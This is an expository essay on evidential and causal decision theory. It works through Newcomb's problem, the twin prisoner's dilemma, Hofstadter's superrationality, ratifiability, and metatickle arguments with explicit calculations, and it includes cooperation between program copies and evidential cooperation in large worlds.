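# Evidential decision theory and ratifiability: how an agent should reason about others who decide as it does

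## What do evidential and causal decision theory say about a choice against a copy?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are the two best-known accounts of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. They agree about almost every ordinary choice. They disagree when an option is evidence of something good but does not help cause it, as when an agent faces a copy of itself. Suppose two copies of a program run on separate machines, and each must decide whether to give up a little so that the other gains a lot. Neither can influence the other, but each can be almost certain that they will both choose the same way. An agent that follows EDT treats this expected match as a reason to be generous, and an agent that follows CDT does not.

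Philosophers have argued over this question since 1969, first through a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, then through the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Computer scientists took up the question later. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) observed that when a program deals with others running the same source code, their decisions echo its own.

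### Two ways to compute an expected value

In both evidential and causal decision theory, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility. An agent chooses among several acts, each of which can lead to several outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. It also has degrees of belief, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. An act's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

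The difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is a waste whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. She mistakenly ignores that studying raises her chance of passing. If passing has a utility of 10, studying has a utility of −1, and the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without, then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4.

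The figures 0.9 and 0.4 are conditional probabilities. The probability of X given A, written P(X | A), equals P(X and A) divided by P(A), which is the share of cases with A in which X also holds. It measures how strongly A counts as evidence for X, regardless of why A is evidence for X. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads should raise the probability of heads on the next toss, although the first toss doesn't affect the second. The student's choice is evidence about the outcome because it influences the outcome, so conditional probabilities give her the right answer. The two theories give competing accounts of what she should do when her choice is evidence about an outcome it doesn't influence.

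Stating the difference exactly takes one more notion. A state, written K, is a full description of everything relevant to the payoff that the choice cannot causally affect. Passing the exam is not a state in this sense, because studying affects it; how hard the examiner made the paper is part of one. An act and a state together settle the payoff, u(A, K), or its average where some chance remains. EDT ranks acts by

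V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

and CDT ranks them by

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where the sum runs over all the states. The payoffs are the same in both lines. The only change is that V weighs each state by its probability given the act, while U weighs it by the probability it has anyway. V therefore measures how good the news would be that one had done A, and U measures what one could expect A to achieve. If the act is no evidence about the state, P(K | A) equals P(K) and the two values coincide. A Newcomb-like problem is a decision in which they can differ, because the choice is evidence about a state that it does not cause.

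EDT goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which uses no notion of causation. The causal alternative began with a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker suggested to David Lewis that an agent should replace P(K | A) with the probability of "if I were to do A, K would hold". *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a 1976 discussion paper by Gibbard and Harper that was published in 1978, developed this proposal and introduced the letters V and U. It starts from the idea that a person weighing a major decision asks, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. Brian Skyrms and Lewis later moved the causal information into the description of the states, which gives the simple formula for U above. The versions differ in awkward cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as equivalent wherever their background assumptions hold, as they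 do in the problems below.

### Newcomb's problem

The two theories disagree about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already predicted the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

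| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. It therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state, and CDT always favours a dominant option. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is there. Then U(one box) is 1,000,000q and U(two boxes) is 1,000,000q + 1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of q, so the agent doesn't need a view about q.

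For EDT the accuracy of the predictor matters. Call it p, and suppose it is the same whichever option the agent takes. Then

V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

For an EDT agent facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If the predictor is right with probability p, the two options have equal expected value when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, so the agent takes one box whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

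Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the threshold in a more general form, in which the predictor may be better at spotting one-boxers than two-boxers. The average of the two accuracies must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This threshold is barely above 0.5. A predictor who forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right about all the one-boxers and wrong about all the two-boxers, so the average is exactly 0.5 and the choice carries no information about the box. With any higher average, the choice carries some information, and the extra 0.0005 is enough to make up for the thousand that a one-boxer gives up.

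The dominance argument for two-boxing does not apply if the columns are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", because two-boxing no longer does better in both. If the forecast is right, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is wrong, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. But whether the forecast is right depends on what the agent now does, so these columns are not states in the sense that U requires. CDT gives the same answer as before once the calculation takes this dependence into account.

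Lewis favoured taking both boxes. His *Why Ain'cha Rich?* describes one-boxers as convinced by a certain kind of conditional: if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not. Two-boxers accept these conditionals but think them irrelevant, because the agent can no longer affect whether the million is there. Philosophers remain divided, and Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of them with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

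### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

The prisoner's dilemma is older than Newcomb's problem. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation devised it in 1950 and Albert Tucker named it, as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, recounted. Two players, out of contact, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that serve throughout what follows, a player gets:

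| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defection dominates because it yields 2 more than cooperation if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other player defects. Yet if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each have got by both cooperating.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma the other player has the same decision procedure, and both players know it. The twin's choice is causally out of reach, so for each player it is the state. If q is the probability that the twin cooperates, then

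U(cooperate) = 3q

U(defect) = 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

and defection leads by 1 + q. No value of q reverses this, so a CDT agent defects against a stranger, a sibling or a perfect duplicate.

Now let m be the probability that the twin makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. EDT compares

V(cooperate) = 3m

V(defect) = 1 × m + 5 × (1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperation has the higher value when m exceeds 5/7, or about 0.714. For an exact copy, m is 1, so cooperation is worth 3 and defection 1. When m is 0.9, cooperation is worth 2.7 and defection 1.4. When m is 0.7, defection is slightly better, at 2.2 to 2.1.

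The threshold is much higher here than in Newcomb's problem solely because the payoffs differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* writes the same comparison with letters in place of numbers, and solving it for m gives a rule that depends on two gaps. The first is the gap between the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone (here 5 − 0 = 5), and the second is the gap between the payoffs for cooperating together and defecting together (here 3 − 1 = 2). The threshold is the first gap divided by the sum of both. With Newcomb's sums of money, the gaps are $1,001,000 and $999,000, so the threshold is 0.5005. The larger the second gap is relative to the first, the less alike the players need to be before EDT favours cooperation.

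### Is every prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem?

One rule covers both cases, as we should expect if Lewis was right that they are a single problem. Steven Brams had already shown, in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), that making Newcomb's problem symmetrical gives it the payoff structure of the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis went further and argued that the two are the same problem by changing the inessential details of each until they matched.

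In David Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner sees a transparent box with $1,000 and may take it or leave it. If he leaves it, the other prisoner gets $1,000,000. Each prisoner may therefore get a million in addition to any thousand he takes, but nothing he does now affects whether he will. He gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand. Newcomb's problem is the same, except that the million depends on a prediction that he will leave his own thousand.

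Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. On his account, a Newcomb problem needs only a process whose outcome could serve as grounds for predicting the agent's choice and isn't affected by that choice. The process can run after the choice, and nobody has to form a belief, since a machine could run it and release the money according to the result. The obvious process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and watch what it does. The replica could be a living person or a computer simulation, and it need not be a good one because the required accuracy is low. The most readily available replica of a prisoner is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. Whether the other prisoner leaves the thousand is therefore the outcome of a potentially predictive process, so each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem.

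If this is right, anyone who would cooperate with a like-minded partner because cooperators tend to meet cooperators has the same reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Lewis would take both boxes, so he held that one should defect however alike the partners are. He also thought the argument answered the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too far-fetched to teach anything, because prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

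It is less clear than that suggests how often the two theories really conflict. The 0.5005 threshold assumes a prize a thousand times larger than the temptation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, evidential decision theory favours cooperation only if the partner matches one's choice more than 71% of the time, and many partners will not. Lewis noted in a footnote that both theories favour defection if the players are too unlike, if they are apt to choose at random, or if the payoffs are unfavourable. He was willing to call even these cases versions of Newcomb's problem. On the definition given earlier, a case is Newcomb-like only if one's choice is some evidence about the partner's, which excludes two strangers whose choices are wholly independent.

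Others have denied the identity outright. Howard Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, held that some but not all prisoner's dilemmas are paired Newcomb problems, and that only some Newcomb problems are prisoner's dilemmas, since the predictor must have preferences of the right kind. The cases behind his view depend on where a player's confidence in a match comes from. Imagine a player who is 99% sure that she will defect and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that her partner will. She is then about 98% sure that they will do the same thing. But if she learned that she had cooperated, she would still expect her partner to defect. Cooperation has a V of 0.03 and defection 1.04, so EDT agrees with CDT. The 5/7 in the twin case is therefore a threshold for the probability of a match *given each option*, and confidence that both players will choose alike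 is not enough. Lewis's own argument is unaffected, because it rests on the other player being a replica, but the example does rule out the careless version in which any two people who expect to choose alike face Newcomb's problem.

José Luis Bermúdez raises a different objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him with Susan Hurley among those who think the two puzzles differ significantly. He argues that players who are confident enough of being replicas can no longer take seriously the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, and that a player who sees only two possible outcomes is not in a prisoner's dilemma at all. The objection is weak when the players are merely similar. With a match probability of 0.8, EDT already favours cooperation, yet each player still gives a mismatch a one-in-five chance. The objection is stronger for an exact copy, because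 the dominance argument for defecting then relies on outcomes, such as defecting while the copy cooperates, that both players know will not occur. Much of the disagreement between EDT and causal decision theory is about whether an agent may still reason from such outcomes.

### Superrationality

One defence of cooperation does not use conditional probabilities. In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter described a letter he had sent to twenty friends. It invited each to choose once between cooperating and defecting against all nineteen others, with the same payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0 for each pairing. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

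Hofstadter argued that if reasoning well leads to an answer, it leads everyone who reasons well to the same answer. Two pupils in different counties can both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39 without communicating. If one of them first writes 49 and then corrects it, she changes her belief about what the other pupil wrote, but not what the other pupil wrote. Hofstadter concluded that the players should likewise see that they will all give the same answer, ask which answer is better for each of them if all give it, and cooperate. He called a group of reasoners "superrational" if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on it, and so on indefinitely.

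Hofstadter's argument is strongest in showing that a player can infer the others' conclusion from her own, and weaker in showing what that conclusion should be. He noted that the reasoning supports itself whether it ends in cooperation or defection, and called this a benign circle. A CDT agent can therefore fully accept the arithmetic analogy and reply that defection is the rational choice for everyone, even though the resulting $19 is regrettable. Hofstadter gets from "we will all do the same" to "so cooperate" by comparing $57 with $19, which amounts to calculating V on the assumption that a match is certain. EDT doesn't need that assumption, since it can work with any degree of similarity, but it gives the same advice to a player who makes it.

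Superrational players can randomize instead of choosing a definite act. Hofstadter checked whether they might do better by cooperating with some common probability p. In the two-player game, each player's expected payoff is then 1 + 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1, so randomizing does not help. It does help in another of his games, where twenty people may each claim a billion dollars by telegram and nobody gets the prize if two or more of them write. Nobody wins if everyone writes or if nobody does. The best common rule is to write with probability 1/20, for instance by rolling a twenty-sided die, which gives each player a chance of winning of just under 2%. A player who loses the roll will be tempted to write anyway, but Hofstadter answered that somebody who would give in never really decided to abide by the die.

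To his disappointment, fourteen of his twenty friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. The cooperators he quoted had not reasoned as he hoped either. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector. The result does not refute superrationality, which concerns ideal reasoners who know that the others are ideal reasoners too, but it shows that twenty clever people were far from being copies of one another. Among the other nineteen players, a cooperator had five cooperators and a defector had six. A player who knew those proportions would have had almost no evidence from their own choice about the others' choices, so EDT would also have favoured defecting.

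### Choices that refer to themselves

Scott Buresh, one of the defectors, assumed that everybody was going through the same mental process as he was. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn roughly three times as much by defecting, and defected. But this calculation was also part of his mental process. If the others were like him, they also made it and defected, so his estimate of one third no longer held once he acted on it.

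A choice is self-referential when its best answer depends on facts about how the agent makes that choice. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is not like this, because the weather is the same however one deliberates. Against a twin, the agent wants to know what the twin will do. The twin will do whatever their shared procedure yields for this problem, which the agent is still working out. The strength of the evidence also depends on how the agent decides. An agent who reasons her way to cooperation can infer that a twin who reasons the same way will cooperate too. If she tosses a private coin instead, the result is no evidence about the twin, and V favours defection. Everitt and colleagues describe the general case as an agent that is part of the world it models, and whose actions both influence that world and provide evidence about it.

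CDT also faces this difficulty. The q in its formula is the agent's current probability that the twin will cooperate, and it should fall as she notices that she is leaning towards defection. This doesn't change CDT's recommendation in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because defection beats cooperation by 1 + q for any value of q. With other payoffs, a change in q can change which option CDT recommends, so leaning towards one option may give the agent evidence that another is better.

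EDT has its own version of the problem. Suppose the agent has followed V and settled on cooperating with a near-perfect copy. She is now almost certain that the copy is cooperating too, and if it is, defecting would bring her 5 and cooperating only 3. Cooperating was the option V favored, but it no longer looks best once she takes the copy's cooperation as given. One proposed repair is to add a ratifiability test, which an option passes only if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. Cooperating with a copy seems to fail this test, so it is unclear whether adding it can make EDT coherent without removing the reason to cooperate that distinguished EDT from CDT.

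## How much does one agent's choice reveal about another's, and does self-knowledge cancel it?

Two deterministic programs with the same code and the same input produce the same output, so an agent that knows it faces such a copy can infer the copy's act from its own. The evidence is weaker if any of these conditions fails. Copies that receive different inputs, such as different clock readings, may act differently if the code uses the difference. If the code draws random numbers, they may act differently even on the same input.

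Agents that are not copies can still decide alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The agents may share an origin, as AI systems built on the same base model or organisms with genes in common do, or they may have worked on similar problems and separately arrived at similar solutions. Hofstadter's superrational players also choose alike without being copies, but his argument requires a symmetric game, as *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) makes explicit. Players with different stakes, or with different information about each other, face different problems, so correct reasoning may lead them to different acts.

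### From one act to the other

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the twin prisoner's dilemma as a causal diagram. In the simplified version below, arrows run from causes to effects, and a policy is the rule, possibly random, that produces an agent's acts.

```
            shared source code
              |            |
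              v            v
      agent's policy    twin's policy
              |            |
              v            v
        agent's act     twin's act
              |            |
              +-> payoff <-+
```

The agent's act is evidence about the twin's act even though no arrow leads from one to the other, because inference can run against the arrows. If the agent cooperates, its policy is more likely to be cooperative, and so the source code is more likely to be code that compiles into a cooperative policy. That in turn makes it more likely that the twin has such a policy too and will cooperate. A route like this, which starts by going up an arrow, is usually called a backdoor path. EDT conditions on the act, so it takes the path into account. CDT evaluates the act as if something outside the diagram had set it, which deletes the arrow from policy to act and closes the path.

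It is less obvious whether setting the agent's policy would also change the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two readings. On the physical reading, the change affects only what the compiler produced on this one machine, so the twin's policy stays the same. On the logical reading, the change affects what the code compiles into on any machine, so the twin's policy changes too. Functional decision theory, a newer rival to both EDT and CDT, uses the logical reading and recommends cooperating. An agent following EDT doesn't need to choose between the readings, because its act is evidence about the twin's act under both.

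Whether an agent's act is evidence about its twin's depends on what the agent already knows. In this version of the problem, both players know that the code will give them the same policy, but neither can find out what the policy does except by deciding. If the agent already knew its full policy, that knowledge would screen off its act from the twin's, because the act could add no information about the source code and so none about the twin.

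### Copies with an unknown rate of cooperation

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two copies each cooperate with the same probability p, and each makes its own independent random draw. Neither knows p. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average of p is 1/2. For a given p, both cooperate with probability p², and the average of p² is 1/3. So

P(twin cooperates | agent cooperates) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

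and by symmetry the twin also matches a defection with probability 2/3. Using the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 and defection 5 − 4 × 2/3 = 7/3. EDT defects, although the other player is a copy.

Suppose instead the agent thinks extreme rates are more likely than middling ones. The Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, a U-shaped curve that is highest near 0 and 1, has the same average of 1/2, but the average of p² rises to 3/8. The match probability is then 3/4, cooperation is worth 2.25 and defection 2, so EDT cooperates. For any prior that is symmetric about 1/2, the match probability is 1/2 plus twice the variance of p, and EDT cooperates if the variance exceeds 3/28, or about 0.107. The uniform prior has a variance of 0.083 and the U-shaped one 0.125.

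If the agent knows p exactly, the variance is zero. If p is 0.9, for example, the copies will do the same thing 82% of the time, but the twin cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 4.6 for defecting. Partial knowledge also reduces how much the agent's choice reveals about the twin's. An agent that started from the uniform prior and has since watched its program cooperate in eight of ten earlier rounds should put the chance of the twin's cooperation at 10/13 if it cooperates itself and at 9/13 if it defects. The difference has fallen from 1/3 to 1/13, and defecting now has a much higher expected payoff under EDT. The copies are as similar as before, but the agent has already learned from the record most of what it could have learned from its next act.

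The example suits an agent that acts from habit or by a fixed random rule. It is less suited to an agent that calculates V and acts on the result, because that agent no longer chooses its act at random with probability p.

### Functional similarity as shared information

Meulemans and colleagues offer a general measure, which they call functional similarity. Their agent is unsure which policy π it is running and which environment ν it is in, where ν includes any other agents. It has a prior w over the combinations. For one combination, the degree of functional similarity is

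S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

The numerator is the probability that this policy and this environment occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two were independent. The average of S over the prior is the mutual information between policy and environment, the standard measure of how much learning one uncertain quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose an agent and its partner are each equally likely to be one that always cooperates or one that always defects. If their choices are certain to match, the agent's choice gives an average of 1 bit of information about the partner's. The average falls to 0.53 bits if the probability of a match is 0.9, and to zero if it is one half. At 5/7, where EDT becomes indifferent in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the average is only 0.14 bits, so fairly little shared information can be enough for cooperation.

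Meulemans and colleagues proved that an agent whose prior treats its policy and environment as independent behaves just like a conventional learner, which doesn't regard its own policy as part of the world it is learning about. Under any other prior, the agent's own actions can be evidence about its environment. They build on this in proposing an "embedded equilibrium" for games between such agents.

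The measure registers any kind of dependence. A partner certain to do the opposite also yields 1 bit, even though defecting against that partner earns 5 and cooperating earns 0. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence need not come from similarity, and they kept the name because similarity is the case that interests them. The measure also describes an agent's beliefs rather than the two programs themselves, so an agent that is certain of its own policy gets a value of zero even against an exact copy, as in the example with a known p.

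Meulemans and colleagues appeal to simplicity to justify a prior that links an agent's policy to the policies of others. A world in which several agents share code takes less code to describe than one in which each agent is different, so a prior that favours short descriptions will link their policies. They also proved that a linked prior predicts at least as well, on average, as the unlinked prior built from the same parts. But they take that average over the linked prior itself, so the result cannot show that the links are real, and they describe cases in which strong links don't improve the predictions at all.

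### Many similar agents

A weak correlation with one other agent may not be worth acting on, but an agent may be weakly correlated with very many others, and the effects can add up. Suppose each member of a large group can give up $100 to give every other member $1, and that an agent's own gift raises the probability of each other member's gift by two percentage points. Under CDT, giving loses the agent $100 whatever the group's size. Under EDT, each other member adds two cents to the expected value of giving, so giving is better once there are more than 5,000 others.

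The evidence adds up like this because the agent makes its sacrifice only once. In Hofstadter's game with twenty friends, by contrast, a cooperator gave up the gain from defecting in each of nineteen pairings. The sacrifice and the benefit both grew in proportion to the number of pairings, so the required match probability stayed at 5/7.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) carried the idea to its limit. If the universe is vast, it probably contains many civilisations that can never affect one another, and some of their inhabitants may decide much as people on Earth do. Anyone who takes the values of those inhabitants into account thereby gets evidence that they do likewise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gave this a formal model. Agents belong to types, which differ in values and circumstances. An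 agent's expected utility is

(what it produces for itself) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t) × (what an agent of type t produces for it)

where n is the number of agents, p(t) is the probability that any other agent is of type t, and the sum runs over the types. As n grows, the second term swamps the first, and what the agent does for itself hardly counts.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is right should follow EDT when there are enough correlated agents, because more such agents raise the stakes on EDT but not on CDT.

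All this depends on which agents the agent counts as similar. Treutlein divides the others into those who share the agent's decision procedure and those whose acts are independent of its own. The independent agents don't affect the comparison, since they do the same whichever option the agent takes. In a large enough universe, their number doesn't matter, but which types they belong to does. Suppose half of all agents share the agent's values and half have other values. Measured by the agent's values, each agent who shares them loses 1 unit by compromising, and each agent with other values who compromises adds 2. If the decision procedure is equally common in both halves, compromise is worthwhile. If 90% of the like-minded half have it and only 30% of the other half do, the agent should expect to lose 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 per agent and gain 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.3, so compromise isn't worthwhile.

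DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, finds something like the second case plausible, since agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Some correlations might even be negative. Treutlein mentions the possibility that agents outside the group are more likely to act uncooperatively if the agent cooperates, but sets it aside for simplicity. Large numbers magnify errors in these estimates. With 10,000 others in the group that gives away dollars, a gift has a net value of $100 if the correlation is two percentage points, but loses $50 if it is half a point. Nobody has a method for measuring correlations with distant strangers anywhere near that precisely.

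### Tickles and metatickles

In the 1980s several philosophers who accepted EDT wanted it to give the same answer as CDT in Newcomb's problem. They argued that a self-aware agent already knows whatever she could learn from her act.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) describes a case in which smoking does not cause lung cancer, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence of the gene, so EDT seems to advise against it, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. Suppose half the population carries the gene, 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers feel a craving, and 90% of those with the craving smoke, against 10% of those without. Then 74% of smokers carry the gene, compared with 26% of non-smokers. But among people who feel the craving, 80% carry the gene whether they smoke or not. Once someone has noticed her craving, smoking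 gives her no further evidence about the gene, so EDT permits her to smoke if she would enjoy it.

Philosophers call the craving a "tickle", after an example in which an agent feels a tickle in her left little finger only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Real agents may have no such signal. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, the "metatickle", which is a full statement T of her own beliefs and desires. His argument runs as follows.

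Something in the agent's make-up, call it C, causes both her choice and the predictor's forecast of it. A rational agent chooses on the basis of her beliefs and desires, so C can influence her act A only by influencing them. Once T is given, C makes no further difference to the act:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Independence is symmetric, so given T, the act is no evidence about C:

P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A)

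The act was evidence about the state K, here the contents of the box, only by way of C. Therefore

P(K | T and A) = P(K | T)

An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires is certain of T, so these are her probabilities. V and U are equal for her, and she takes both boxes.

The assumption that C affects the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires needs the most scrutiny, because C might also affect the rule by which she turns them into a choice. According to Khan, Eells replies that the agent believes whatever else made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, will overwhelm any such effect.

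Richard Jeffrey dropped the appeal to a common cause. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then she has already taken in whatever she could learn from her act. He developed ratifiability from this idea.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, granted Eells's claim that deliberation would make acts and states independent, but argued that this was not enough. In his example, he is sitting in a cinema and wants popcorn, but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if this signal moves him to. Going and finding popcorn is very good, going in vain is very bad, staying when there was popcorn is bad, and staying when there was none is so-so.

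CDT advises staying, since there is almost certainly no popcorn. EDT advises going, because going is a near-certain sign of popcorn. If he deliberates as Eells recommends, he sees that V favours going and concludes that he will go. His act is then no further evidence of popcorn, as Eells promised, but only because deliberating has already made him nearly sure that there is some. If he applied EDT and CDT to his new beliefs, both would advise going.

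According to Sobel, independence guarantees the causalist answer only where one option dominates. Two-boxing dominates in Newcomb's problem, so what the agent ends up believing makes no difference there. Defection also dominates in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so the popcorn case doesn't help someone who wants EDT to cooperate with a copy. If self-knowledge really removes the correlation with the copy, EDT defects.

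### Deliberation as a process

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent gets from her initial beliefs to her final ones. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, models this process for Newcomb's problem with three quantities that change as the agent thinks: her probability x that she will end up taking both boxes, her probability a that the million is there if she takes one box, and her probability b that it is there if she takes both.

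Under one rule, from Skyrms, x rises while two-boxing has the higher V and falls while one-boxing has it. Under the other, which Huttegger calls the independence dynamics, a and b move towards each other until they are equal, and then stay equal. This second rule assumes that the agent keeps learning about her own inclinations, so her act reveals less and less that she doesn't already know.

If a starts at 0.9 and b at 0.1, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so the agent leans towards one-boxing and x falls. Meanwhile, a and b converge. Once they differ by less than 0.001, the extra $1,000 outweighs the remaining evidence, so two-boxing has the higher V and x rises towards 1. Huttegger shows that deliberation ends in two-boxing from any starting point. In an earlier model by Skyrms, a and b converged only as the agent became certain of one option, so deliberation could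 stall in indecision close to one-boxing. Huttegger replies that an agent has no reason to stop deliberating merely because two options are tied, while she could still learn something from her act.

Under the same rules, an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma would switch from cooperating to defecting much sooner, because the probability of a match has to fall only to 5/7.

The argument rests mostly on the assumption that a and b converge. Once they are equal, V and U coincide by definition, and the rest follows from dominance. The model's contribution is to show that an early lean towards one-boxing won't trap the agent. Huttegger gives reasons to expect convergence, namely that deliberation produces information and that an agent's beliefs and desires eventually take in everything relevant to her choice. He allows that either can fail, because deliberation may never settle or the predictor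 may know something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection. An agent acts with "integrity", in his sense, if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule that she endorses. He holds that EDT and CDT conflict only where an agent believes that she lacks integrity and that hidden factors partly determine her choice.

Lewis had objected to Eells that many people cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act, and that a decision theory should serve them too. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is also demanding, since its users must weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. That is a fair defence of the idealisation, but EDT and CDT still conflict for the people Lewis had in mind.

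Khan found a further limit by applying the model to a case with no dominant option. Death, a reliable predictor, will wait for Tereza tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. She can stay in Damascus, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of 1, and surviving is worth 10. Let a and b now be her probabilities that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and if she flees. Then

V(stay) = 10a

V(flee) = 9 − 10b

and staying is better whenever a + b exceeds 0.9. If a and b approach each other at equal speed, their sum never changes, so the starting values settle the outcome. If Death is right 99% of the time either way, the sum is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and Tereza stays. If Death foresees 99% of decisions to stay but only 80% of decisions to flee, the sum is 0.81, and she flees. A causal deliberator facing the 99% predictor ends up torn, fleeing with a probability of 0.474. Khan shows that evidential deliberation would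 reach that figure only if a and b converged by a particular route and at just the right speed.

### An exact copy

None of these models includes a copy, and a copy poses an immediate problem for the metatickle. The common cause is now the source code, which includes the procedure that turns beliefs and desires into a choice. Suppose an agent knows its beliefs and desires perfectly, and its copy has the same ones. The agent doesn't yet know what choice their shared procedure will produce, and its act reveals that choice. Given T, the agent can still be certain that its copy chooses as it does, so cooperation is still worth 3 and defection 1.

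More introspection need not make the agent's choice less informative about its copy's. Suppose the agent notices, partway through deliberating, that it leans towards cooperation with probability 0.8. The copy has reached the same point and leans the same way. If each now chose by a private random draw at that rate, the agent's act would give no further evidence about the copy's once the leaning was known, and defection would be worth 4.2 against 2.4 for cooperation. But if both will settle the choice by continuing the same deterministic deliberation, they are certain to match at every later stage, including the final choice.

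This seems to be a counterexample to the claim that EDT and CDT conflict only where an agent lacks integrity. The agent chooses based only on its beliefs, utilities and decision rule, yet its act is still evidence about the copy. Huttegger could reply that the metatickle at the end of deliberation includes the decision itself. Jeffrey made this point about the prisoner's dilemma, where a prisoner who knows his own decision already knows nearly as much about the other's choice as he will after acting. That is true, but the agent gains this knowledge too late to guide its decision, because what it will learn about the copy depends on what it decides.

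An agent may still fail to act as it decided. Suppose it has decided to cooperate and considers the unlikely event that it defects anyway. If only a private accident could cause this, such as a hardware fault on one machine, the copy will still cooperate and the slip brings 5. Knowing the decision then screens off the act, which gives no further evidence about what the copy will do. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which whatever makes one prisoner depart from his decision is likely to affect the other too. In that case the agent should expect the copy to slip as well, and defecting brings 1 where cooperating would have brought 3. Sobel thought the variant possible but far-fetched, since a stroke that stops one prisoner from confessing is very unlikely to strike the other at the same moment. The variant is much less far-fetched for two machines running the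 same program, because a bug in the shared code would make both of them slip.

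## Should an agent act on evidence about choices it does not cause?

Because self-knowledge does not always remove an agent's evidence about a copy's choice, defenders of EDT and CDT still disagree about whether the agent should act on that evidence. Neither side has found a premise that the other must accept, so each has mostly looked for cases in which the other's theory recommends a plainly bad choice.

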